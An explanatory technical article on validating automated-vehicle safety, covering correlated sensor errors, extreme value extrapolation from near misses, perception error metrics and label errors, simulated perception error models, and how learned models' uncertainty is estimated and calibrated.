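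Berk and colleagues describe the dependence between sensors with a correlation coefficient ρ. For two sensors with the same error probability p, their definition gives:

P(both err) = p² + ρ(p − p²)

When errors are rare and ρ is well above p, ρ is close to the probability that one sensor errs given that the other has erred. The following table shows the effect for p = 1 in 10,000.

| Correlation ρ | Both sensors err | Increase over independence |
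|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million | 11 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,001 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 would look negligible in most statistical work, but here it raises the joint error rate about a hundredfold.

Correlation between sensor errors has an even larger effect on Berk and colleagues' example of a way out of the approval trap. They assume three sensors and pass an object on to the planner only if at least two sensors confirm it. If errors are independent and the target is one error per billion hours, each sensor may err about 1.5 times per 1,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes on the order of 1,000 hours of testing instead of 2 billion. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01, however, each sensor may err only about 3.4 times per 100 million hours under their model,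 and the test takes tens of millions of hours. As they say, this is still a large reduction, but nobody can drive that long before a release.

Redundancy therefore makes the test feasible only if the correlation is weak enough. Berk and colleagues expect it to be weak for sensors that work on different physical principles, but they give no measurements and call for research on it. They also warn that their statistical model can't represent some extreme forms of dependence.

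Sensors can have correlated errors without influencing each other. Suppose two sensors each miss one object in 100,000 in clear air and one in 100 in dense spray, and the car spends 1% of its time in spray. Within each condition, their errors are independent. Averaged over all driving, each sensor misses about one object in 9,100, but both miss the same object in one case in a million, about 80 times as often as independence would predict. The weather alone produces this correlation, which is 0.009.

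Camera, radar and lidar have different weaknesses. Darkness impairs a camera but not a radar, and dirt on a lidar's cover doesn't affect the camera. But a parked van can hide a pedestrian from all three. The sensors may also share software that combines their data, or use networks trained on the same labelled scenes. If none of those scenes contained a pram at dusk, three kinds of sensor may not help the vehicle detect one.

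Measuring the correlation on the road takes about as much driving as measuring the joint failure rate directly. To show that the lidar misses no more than one in 100 of the pedestrians missed by the camera, testers need about 300 camera misses, and so about 3 million pedestrians. The same data would directly show a joint miss rate of one in a million. Targeted tests take less effort because engineers can create conditions in which the camera is already known to fail and check whether the lidar still works. If one sensor is sometimes unavailable, Berk and colleagues suggest restricting when the car may drive itself, adding lighting or cleaning, or calculating with fewer sensors for that share of the time.

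### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers use it to set the height of sea walls when they have ten years of water levels and need to plan for a hundred. Applying it to driving requires a measure of how close the car came to a collision.

*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes several measures of how close a car is to a collision. Time to collision is the time until impact if both road users continue their current motion. The brake threat number is the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision, divided by the deceleration its brakes can deliver. At a value of 1, the car must brake as hard as it can to avoid the collision.

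The difference matters because one second to collision is more dangerous at high speed. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 7 m/s², one second corresponds to a brake threat number of 0.5 at 25 km/h, 1 at 50 km/h and 2 at 100 km/h. The driver can still stop comfortably at 25 km/h, but at 100 km/h the car can avoid the obstacle only by steering around it.

In the peaks-over-threshold method, engineers choose a threshold u, keep only the peaks above it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. If N peaks exceed u in D kilometres, and x is the value at which a collision counts as unavoidable, the estimated rate is:

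collisions per km = (N/D) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far the peaks typically rise above the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the bracketed term becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum. An alternative, block maxima, keeps only the highest value from each stretch of driving. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) gives collision formulas for both methods, but Åsljung prefers peaks over threshold for continuous vehicle data because it discards less.

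Take an invented field test of 200,000 km without a collision, in which the brake threat number peaks above 0.5 on 100 occasions. With σ = 0.08 and x = 1, the result depends on ξ as follows:

| Shape ξ | Share of peaks that reach 1 | Estimated distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.16 | None | Unlimited |
| −0.1 | 0.0055% | 36 million km |
| 0 | 0.19% | 1 million km |
| 0.1 | 0.78% | 260,000 km |

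With 100 peaks, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can barely distinguish these rows. Fitting σ and ξ together offsets part of the difference. Even so, if the best estimate is one collision per million kilometres, the standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about one per 90,000 km. Extrapolation therefore provides a useful best estimate here, but its bound is only slightly stronger than the one per 67,000 km obtained from driving 200,000 km without a collision.

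In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), Åsljung and colleagues obtained more encouraging results from a 250,000 km field test with human drivers. They found the estimates reasonable compared with rear-end crash statistics. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the method also needed much less driving than the ordinary test. Fitting the model only to the most extreme events made the drivers look significantly safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their training as test drivers. Training may be the reason, but the estimate also changed with the choice of events, and a comparison with average crash rates can't show whether the training or that choice explains the result.

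The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary driving that doesn't follow the tail model, but low enough to leave enough peaks. Engineers often look for a range of thresholds in which the estimated shape stays constant, which requires experience. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson tested three automatic methods in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017), and all three picked plausible thresholds.

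The choice of near-miss measure also has a large effect on the estimate. *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Åsljung et al., 2016) compared a measure of closeness to a collision with a measure of closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. The second was more robust, and the larger field test confirmed this. Even a good measure can mislead, however. In later simulations of cars cutting in, the brake threat number, which assumed that current accelerations would continue, counted four times as many failures as a version calculated afterwards from what had actually happened.

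### Recent work on automated vehicles

Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) continue this approach with field data from Volvo Cars in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*. They also use the brake threat number, choose the threshold by several criteria, and report the mean time between failures with confidence intervals. Most of them work for the Volvo Group, so an independent replication would be valuable.

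The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues applied extreme value models to data that automated vehicles recorded on arterial roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These models estimate the short-term crash risk on a stretch of road, not the failure rate of the vehicle's own software.

Two studies show how hard it is to check an extrapolation from near misses to crashes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which uses data from Waymo's automated cars, had no crash records to compare with. It instead compared predicted with observed near misses in held-out data, and the model underestimated the less severe ones. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) had crash records, but their locations were too imprecise to match to individual near misses. Good predictions of near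 misses support the model within the range of the data, but the collision estimate lies beyond that range.

The same mathematics can estimate false braking from a measure of how close the software came to intervening wrongly. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) proposes extreme value estimation for this kind of system. Betschinske and colleagues report that the existing proposals require values from inside the software, so an outside tester can't apply them to a finished car without the manufacturer's help.

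### Failures without a near miss

Extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for late braking. A driver sometimes brakes slightly late, less often very late, and rarely too late to avoid a collision, so the mild cases contain information about the severe ones.

This pattern does not hold when a detector misses an object entirely. If it never reports the woman crossing at dusk, the car doesn't brake, and a brake threat number calculated from the detector's output stays at zero until the impact. If she jumps out of the way, the log contains no sign of a near miss.

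Suppose the invented car brakes late in a way that causes one collision per million kilometres, as the fitted tail predicts, but also hits an object it failed to detect once per 500,000 km. Its true collision rate is then about one per 330,000 km, three times the tail's estimate. The 200,000 km test has a 67% chance of including no collision with an undetected object, and recording more near misses from late braking would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

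Counting false collision predictions to estimate false braking is safer than counting near misses to estimate collisions. If the decision logic can brake only when a collision is predicted, a false prediction must precede every false braking event. There is no similar guarantee that a near miss precedes a collision.

Åsljung recognises part of the problem. He writes in his thesis that the measure must register closeness to failure from every cause, and he lists the effect of sensor errors as an open question in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (2017). His comparison with crash statistics covered only human drivers and rear-end collisions. A human driver's inattention varies by degrees, which suits the method. An automated car may have few near misses because it brakes early for everything it detects, yet still fail completely for the few objects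 it doesn't detect.

Engineers can fit separate models to failures with different causes and use the failure-free formula for failures that occur without warning. The near-miss measure can register an undetected pedestrian only if it uses a source other than the detector under test, such as an additional reference sensor or human labels.

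## Testing a perception model: reference data, error measures and driving risk

To find pedestrians that a detector never reports, testers record a scene, establish where every road user really was, match each reported object to a real one, count the errors and compare the count with a limit. Their choices at each step can change the result.

### From a recording to a count of errors

Suppose testers record the dusk crossing at ten frames per second. Labellers draw a box around the pedestrian in every frame, and these boxes serve as the reference truth. A program pairs the detector's boxes with the labels. A pair is a hit (true positive), an unpaired label is a miss (false negative), and an unpaired detection is a false detection (false positive).

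The program pairs two boxes only if they are close enough. The nuScenes tracking benchmark allows up to 2 metres between their centres. KITTI uses intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and requires at least 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for a car.

Seen from above, let the pedestrian's box be a 60 cm square, and let the detector report a box of the same size too far to one side:

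| Sideways error | IoU | Required IoU 0.5 | Required IoU 0.25 | Centres within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.71 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 0.2 m | 0.50 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 0.3 m | 0.33 | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| 0.5 m | 0.09 | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| 1.9 m | 0 | Miss | Miss | Hit |

Each miss in the table also produces a false detection, because the detector's box is not matched to any reference box. The distance rule accepts an error of 1.9 metres, which could make a pedestrian in the car's lane appear to be at the kerb. The stricter overlap rule rejects an error of 30 cm, which would rarely affect the decision to brake.

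*Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) describes a case where the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 12 metres long and the detector's box covers the last 4 metres, the centres are 4 metres apart and the IoU is 0.33. The centre-distance and IoU rules both count a miss and a false detection, although the box is correct where the car might hit the truck.

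*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a predicted box overlaps an obstacle well but leaves its near side uncovered. One remedy it discusses is support distance error, which compares the car's distance to the predicted object with its distance to the real one. For the half-detected truck, this error is zero along the road. The paper also proposes its own metric, which places simple constraints on ordinary 3D boxes, and checks it against collision rates in simulation.

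Hoss lists many more choices that affect the count. In nuScenes, a correctly located pedestrian classified as a cyclist counts as both a miss and a false detection. The benchmark also evaluates only two frames per second, so a detection gap of almost half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres, can go unnoticed. Testers should also compare each label with what the planner had received at the labelled moment, since a car at that speed travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

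Hoss concludes that no definition of hits and misses can be fully objective, because labelling always requires some judgement. He accepts counts of hits and misses as evidence in a safety argument only if the testers state their rules clearly. Even a detector with no misses or false detections may be unsafe if it gets an object's speed wrong.

### Why average precision says little about safety

Benchmarks usually summarise the counts as average precision. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this threshold varies.

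Two detectors with the same recall, and possibly the same average precision, can pose different driving risks. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h, 15 metres from a pedestrian in its lane, and needs about 9 metres to stop. If its detector misses her for the next two seconds, which is 20 frames at ten frames per second, the car travels 16.7 metres, far enough to hit her. Another detector also misses pedestrians in 20 frames, but the frames are non-consecutive and the pedestrians are 80 metres away. Software that retains a detected object for a tenth of a second bridges every gap.

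*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) gives four reasons why such scores reveal little about safety. The scores don't account for how long an error lasts, in which direction a box is displaced, or whether the object matters to the car's current manoeuvre. They also don't account for the planner. One planner may cope well with false detections and badly with wrong classes, while another does the reverse. A better metric could address the first three problems, but *PEM* argues that no metric can suit every planner.

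### Weighting errors by danger

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides measures of an object's relevance into those based on time, distance and reachability. Time to collision is the most common measure. Distance-based measures such as braking distance have the advantage of directly providing a threshold within which an object is critical.

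*EPSM* (2025) combines time to collision with the likely severity of an impact, which depends on the type of object. A missed pedestrian therefore counts for more than a missed car at the same time to collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a method that Volk and colleagues first published in 2020. The method takes its safety distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving. It also predicts where each object will be during the time the car needs to brake, so a pedestrian who is still outside the safety distance can count as relevant.

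Such weights can hide dangerous errors. A woman standing at the kerb isn't on a collision course, so she gets no weight based on time to collision, but she may step out a moment later. Hoss similarly warns about excluding areas away from the road, because a pedestrian there may be running towards the junction.

Another option is to compare plans instead of boxes. Philion and colleagues' PKL metric runs a planner once with the detector's objects and once with the labelled ones, and measures how much the planned motion differs. This avoids matching rules, but the same error could give a different result with a planner other than PKL's, which is a model trained to imitate human drivers.

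### From braking distance to a detection requirement

Testers can also start from the car's brakes and calculate where it must first detect a pedestrian. At speed v, with a braking deceleration a, a total delay t and a safety margin m, the distance is:

d = v t + v²/(2a) + m

Let the brakes need 0.5 seconds to respond and the software 0.3 seconds to pass the first detection to the planner. With a margin of 2 metres, the requirement becomes:

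| Speed | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 27 m | 37 m |
| 100 km/h | 79 m | 121 m |

The nuScenes benchmark ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on their class. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a car travelling at 100 km/h can detect a pedestrian early enough.

At the dusk crossing, the pedestrian appears 40 metres from a car travelling at 50 km/h. On a dry road, the detector has 13 metres, or 0.9 seconds, to detect her. At ten frames per second, that is ten frames. The testers can define a failure for the whole crossing as the detector missing her in all ten. If the limit is one failure per 1,000 crossings, they need about 3,000 independent crossings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it.

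The calculation assumes that she stays in the car's path and that the planner brakes as soon as it receives the detection. If the planner instead waits until the last possible moment to brake, a detector that places her 2 metres too far away uses up the whole margin. Placing her 2 metres too close makes the car brake early.

### Errors in the reference data

Labels also contain errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared KITTI's original pedestrian labels with new, high-quality ones and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. The paper's semi-automatic detection method missed up to 66% of these errors. The paper also found that poor-quality relabelling may introduce more errors than it removes. *AutoVDC* (2025) also searched KITTI for wrong labels and found misplaced boxes, wrong classes, and labels for objects almost completely hidden from the camera.

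Counting label errors requires a matching rule as well. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) calls a label missing if no original box overlaps the real object with an IoU above 0.1. A lower threshold would reclassify some missing labels as misplaced.

Reference boxes around moving objects can also be misplaced, because a lidar scans different parts of the scene at slightly different times. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in the datasets it examined, which include Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. A car at 90 km/h travels that far in a tenth of a second. With an error that large, a 2-metre matching rule would count a perfectly located car as both a miss and a false detection.

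Missing labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in a test set and the detector misses 100 of them. The labellers overlook 500, including 60 of those the detector missed, because pedestrians in dark coats are hard for both to see. The measured miss rate is then 40 out of 9,500, or 0.4%, instead of the true 1%. The test also counts 440 correct detections as false positives.

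A reference sensor with a different view reduces this overlap. In an earlier test, Hoss and his colleagues used a camera drone above a junction to check a lidar. The drone could see road users hidden from the lidar, but the testers had to align the two recordings in space and time, and each alignment added an error of about 0.1 metres. For a reference sensor on the ground, an angular error of one degree shifts an object's measured position by 0.3 metres at 15 metres away and by 1.4 metres at 80.

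### Estimating reliability without reference truth

Nobody can label billions of kilometres of driving data by hand. Berk and colleagues have proposed comparing the outputs of a vehicle's sensors instead. If the radar and lidar report an object and the camera doesn't, the majority serves as the reference and the camera's result counts as a miss. A large fleet could collect such results automatically.

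However, if all three sensors miss a pedestrian, the majority vote records no error. If only the lidar detects the pedestrian, the vote counts the two misses as correct and the lidar's detection as false. The vote therefore underestimates shared failures, which matter most for redundancy.

Testers can also look for results that make no physical sense, such as a pedestrian who disappears for one frame and reappears in the same place. This check finds short gaps in detection but can't reveal a pedestrian the detector never reports. A model's confidence scores have a similar weakness, since they may be high even when the model misses someone on the road.

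### Injecting errors into a driving simulation

To find out which errors lead to collisions, testers can build a perception error model. Piazzoni and colleagues define it as a function that takes the true objects W and returns what perception would report:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

E stands for missed objects, false detections, wrong classes and errors in position or size. The simulator already has a list of where every object is, so the model can add errors to that list and send the result to the real planning software. This avoids simulating camera images and lidar signals.

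The simplest useful model of misses has two states, detected and missed. For example, labelled recordings might contain 10,000 frames in which a pedestrian is detected, 105 of them just before a miss, and 526 frames in which a pedestrian is missed, 105 of them just before a detection. In the simulation, a detected pedestrian then disappears with a probability of about 1% per frame, and a missed one reappears with a probability of 20%. The pedestrian is missed in 5% of frames, in gaps that last five frames on average, or half a second at 10 frames per second. Testers can fit separate probabilities for distance, darkness or the area each sensor covers, and draw position errors from a second distribution.

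*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested such a model with Apollo, an open-source driving system. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light. To compare how short and long gaps in detection affect the car's driving, the researchers varied the share of frames with a detection and the average length of the gaps, and ran each combination at least 30 times. The later *PEM* study fitted its models to nuScenes data and used them to compare camera, lidar and combined setups in three urban scenarios.

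Many perception errors have no consequences. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) ran Apollo with its real perception software in simulations designed to expose weaknesses. Of 1,200 runs, 11 ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination. In one collision, Apollo failed to detect a deer for the entire run.

### What independence in time leaves out

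A simpler error model would treat each frame independently, with a 5% chance of a miss. This gives the right miss rate but almost never produces a long run of misses. The table shows how often the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten frames at the dusk crossing, if the two-state model starts from its long-run average.

| Average gap | Frames missed | All ten frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 s (independent frames) | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion crossings |
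| 0.2 s | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 s | 5% | 1 in 150 |
| 1 s | 5% | 1 in 52 |

All four detectors have the same recall. The third fails in one crossing out of 150, but testers who assume independence would conclude that it practically never fails.

The two-state model can be too optimistic because it gives every missed object the same probability of being detected again. If detection gaps last half a second on average, the model predicts that about one pedestrian in a million goes undetected for five seconds. But if one pedestrian in 1,000 wears a dark coat that the detector can't recognise at all, as with Apollo and the deer, the true figure is about a thousand times higher. Testers can represent this by giving some pedestrians much higher error rates.

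Position errors can also persist from frame to frame. If a detector's errors are independent and typically half a metre, averaging ten frames reduces the error to about 16 cm. But if a badly aligned camera always places objects half a metre to the left, averaging does not reduce the error.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which the average squared deviation from the desired motion stays bounded despite gaps and random noise in perception. It applies them to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adds a bounded bias. The results don't depend on a choice of test runs, but they assume a linear model of the car's motion, and a bounded average is weak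 evidence against rare collisions. If the average squared deviation is 1 m² and a collision requires a deviation of 20 metres, the bound alone shows only that the probability of such a deviation at any given moment is at most 1 in 400.

### Checking whether a new environment fits the model

An error model describes perception in the conditions where testers collected the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines a safety calculation with a check of whether the model applies in other conditions.

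One method divides the system's possible states into small tiles and records how often the perception model gives each estimate in each tile. The true frequencies are unknown, so the method uses confidence intervals for them. It combines these intervals with the known control software and physics to model how the system can move from tile to tile. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the intervals allow.

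For a new environment, they collect more estimates and use Bayesian inference to calculate the probability that the new frequencies lie within the old intervals. They calculate this probability for each tile and take the median. The aim is a nested claim, such as 75% confidence that the system is safe in at least 70% of runs.

They tested the method on two toy problems. In the first, an agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. They then added a constant bias to the estimates to create new environments.

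| Waypoint task | Original environment | Shifted environments |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 4 | 10 |
| Observed success | 100% | 2.5% to 50.5% |
| Confidence that the model fits | 65% to 78% | 0% |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases because Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, which they couldn't clearly assign to either group. The safety calculation was cautious, guaranteeing between 69% and 84% success depending on the starting position. In a separate comparison, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98%. The main results also use 0.5-unit tiles, but the paper doesn't explain why their guarantees are so much lower.

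The second problem was Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must gain momentum to climb a hill. A vision model estimated the car's position from images. The method guaranteed 99.9% success from two starting states, but in both, the car was already close to the goal and moving fast towards it.

The median is a questionable choice for road safety. If the model fits well by day but badly at dusk, and dusk accounts for fewer than half of the tiles, the poor fit may hardly change the median. A high median also isn't enough to support the paper's formal guarantee, which requires the model to fit in every tile.

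The method also assumes that perception errors depend on the current state but not on earlier errors. If they do depend on earlier errors, a wider interval for the miss rate doesn't correct for this. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian in 10 of 200 frames, a simple 95% interval for the miss rate extends up to 9%. Even at 9%, independent misses would produce ten in a row only about three times in 100 billion crossings, whereas a detector whose misses come in half-second gaps has one such failure in 150 crossings.

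Peper and colleagues name model size as their main limitation. The waypoint task has two variables, each divided into 24 steps, which gives 576 tiles. Each tile needed 200 estimates, for a total of about 115,000. With four variables, such as the position and speed of both the car and the pedestrian, the same resolution would require 66 million estimates.

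## How a learned model's uncertainty is estimated and checked

Labelled tests measure a model's average miss rate but give no warning that it may be wrong about the current camera image. Engineers therefore make the model output an uncertainty estimate with each result. Testers can then label the recordings with high estimates first, and the vehicle can slow down when the estimate rises. Both uses require the estimate to be high when the model is wrong, so testers have to check the estimate as well as the model.

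### Probabilities, ensembles and dropout

The cheapest estimate comes with every classifier. The network gives each class a raw score z, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background" give "pedestrian" a probability of 94%. Doubling all three scores raises it to 99.7% but keeps the classes in the same order, so a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The probabilities also have to add up to 100% over the classes the network knows, so if a deer appears, the network still divides 100% among pedestrian, cyclist and background.

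To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights, and run every copy on each image. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. The copies may differ when the training data don't determine the answer, and otherwise tend to agree. An ensemble of five requires five training runs and five network runs per image.

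Dropout sampling produces a similar spread of answers from a single network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it afterwards, but if they leave it on and run the same image 32 times, they get 32 slightly different answers. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) explains that dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the network's weights, so the spread estimates how much uncertainty the training data leave in the answer. The method requires training only one network but running it many times per image. The spread also depends on the share of neurons that engineers choose to switch off, so a given spread doesn't correspond to a fixed level of uncertainty.

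According to *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), methods in which the network directly outputs its uncertainty mostly target aleatoric uncertainty. Ensembles and dropout typically approximate epistemic uncertainty.

### Distance from the training data

Disagreement is only an indirect sign that an input is unfamiliar. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) proposes a network, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), whose uncertainty grows with the distance between a new input and the training examples. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs, which helps preserve distances up to the last layer. SNGP replaces the usual last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from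 the data.

With a single noise-free training example, a common form of Gaussian process gives an input at distance d the following share of the maximum variance:

variance = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how far an example's influence reaches. The variance is zero at the example, 63% of its maximum at a distance of ℓ, and 98% at 2ℓ. SNGP needs only one network and one run per image. The paper reports that, on image and language benchmarks, SNGP was better calibrated and recognized unfamiliar inputs better than other single-network methods.

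### Shared doubt and confident disagreement

Engineers can split an ensemble's uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts using entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

For two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class has 100% and 1 bit when both have 50%. If p₁ to p₅ are the outputs of five models, then:

H(average of p₁…p₅) = average of H(p₁)…H(p₅) + disagreement

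The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder, known as mutual information, estimates the epistemic part. In this invented example, five models each give a probability that a dark shape is a pedestrian:

| Five outputs | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
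| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The average output of an ensemble of five models can't distinguish an ambiguous image from disagreement between the models. If every model's output is uncertain, the image is ambiguous, and a better sensor may help more than further training. If each model is confident but they contradict each other, this suggests that training examples of this kind are missing. All five models can also miss a pedestrian with high confidence. Every part of the estimated uncertainty is then low, so splitting it into parts doesn't reveal the error.

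The split between uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty from image noise depends on the ensemble. Five networks trained on the same recordings can share the same gap in knowledge and still agree. The ensemble then misattributes the uncertainty from that gap to image noise, or shows no uncertainty at all.

For numerical outputs such as a steering angle, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. The total variance is the average of the variances the models predict plus the variance between their predicted values. Many driving networks output only an angle, without a variance, so an ensemble of them can measure only the disagreement between their predicted angles.

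### Checking the numbers against results

Nobody can look at one image and write down the correct uncertainty for it. As Sicking and colleagues point out, testers therefore have to compare estimates with errors over a whole dataset. For class probabilities, the usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort N detections into groups b by confidence and calculate:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

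Take 1,000 invented detections, 100 of them at night:

| Average confidence | Detections by day | Detections at night | Correct overall | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 170 | 30 | 55% | 59% | 30% |
| 80% | 280 | 20 | 78% | 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 450 | 50 | 95% | 98% | 70% |

Overall, the groups hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the detections and are off by 5, 2 and 0 percentage points. The calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.6 points, which looks excellent, but for the night detections alone it is 27.5 points. In the group with 95% confidence, the detector is slightly too cautious by day and far too confident at night, and the two errors cancel exactly.

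Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all raw scores by one number that engineers fit on held-out data. Fitting it on this mixture will hardly change the scores, because the average is already nearly right. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration separately for night, rain, distance and any other condition that matters in the ODD, with enough independent data for each. For example, if 35 of 50 night detections are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 55% to 82%.

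A detector can also be well calibrated without its confidence scores giving any useful warning of errors. The detector in the table is right 81.9% of the time. If it gave every detection a confidence of 81.9%, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores couldn't distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones. The table also omits pedestrians the detector misses, because they have no confidence score.

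### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a model's output into a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. If a detector estimates the distance to a pedestrian, engineers run it on n labelled crossings not used in training and sort the errors by size. To let a share α of ranges miss the true value, they take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 crossings and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, an estimate of 30 metres becomes a range from 28.8 to 31.2 metres.

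For classification, engineers can define the error as one minus the probability the model assigns to the true class, and the output becomes a set of classes such as "pedestrian or cyclist". The method needs the extra labels, but no retraining and hardly any computation.

The guarantee follows from how the errors rank. If the new crossing comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a poor network, although its ranges are wider. The guarantee does require exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 100 crossings is equally probable.

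This condition fails when engineers set the margin using daytime crossings and then apply it at night, because the night crossing always comes last. It also fails when they use neighbouring frames from one video, because the errors in those frames are more like each other than like the errors at a new crossing.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee holds only on average across all crossings. Suppose 90% of crossings happen by day, and the range contains the true distance in 95% of daytime crossings but only 45% of nighttime ones. The overall rate is still the promised 90%. Engineers can set a separate margin for night, but for an error rate α they need at least 1/α − 1 night crossings, which is 999 for an error rate of one in 1,000 and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the largest recorded error, and the range becomes infinite. Conformal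 prediction therefore still needs large samples when failures must be rare.

### Where the uncertainty gets lost

Suppose the perception module at the dusk crossing calculates a 70% probability that the woman is standing and a 30% probability that she is walking into the road. If it passes on only the more likely state, the later modules treat her as standing. A planner that received both states and their probabilities would have to allow for a 30% chance that she will be in the vehicle's lane.

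Position errors also grow along the chain. Suppose the pedestrian's measured position in each frame has a typical error of 0.2 metres. A speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart is then typically wrong by 2.8 m/s, twice walking speed. Fitting a line to ten frames reduces this to 0.22 m/s if the errors are independent, which still shifts her predicted position by 0.44 metres after two seconds. If the object list contains her speed but not its uncertainty, the prediction module can't distinguish a good estimate from a nearly worthless one.

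Uncertainty is usually lost in the handover between modules, where a threshold removes weak detections and the list keeps only one class, one position and one speed for each remaining detection. One goal of THI's *Focus area I*, a research programme on perception, is to quantify uncertainty for the prediction stage.

Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *SUPER-AD* that current end-to-end planners treat perception as fully reliable even in ambiguous scenes. Their camera-only system estimates aleatoric uncertainty for each point on a map of the drivable area and passes it to the planner. *UncAD* (2025) makes the same criticism of how planners use the road maps that cars build as they drive. Its method predicts a probability distribution for each map coordinate and uses these distributions to generate and choose paths.

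Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *CATPlan* that the planner's output often lacks an uncertainty estimate too. They train a model to predict the planner's loss, a measure of how bad its path is, and use the predicted loss to predict collisions.

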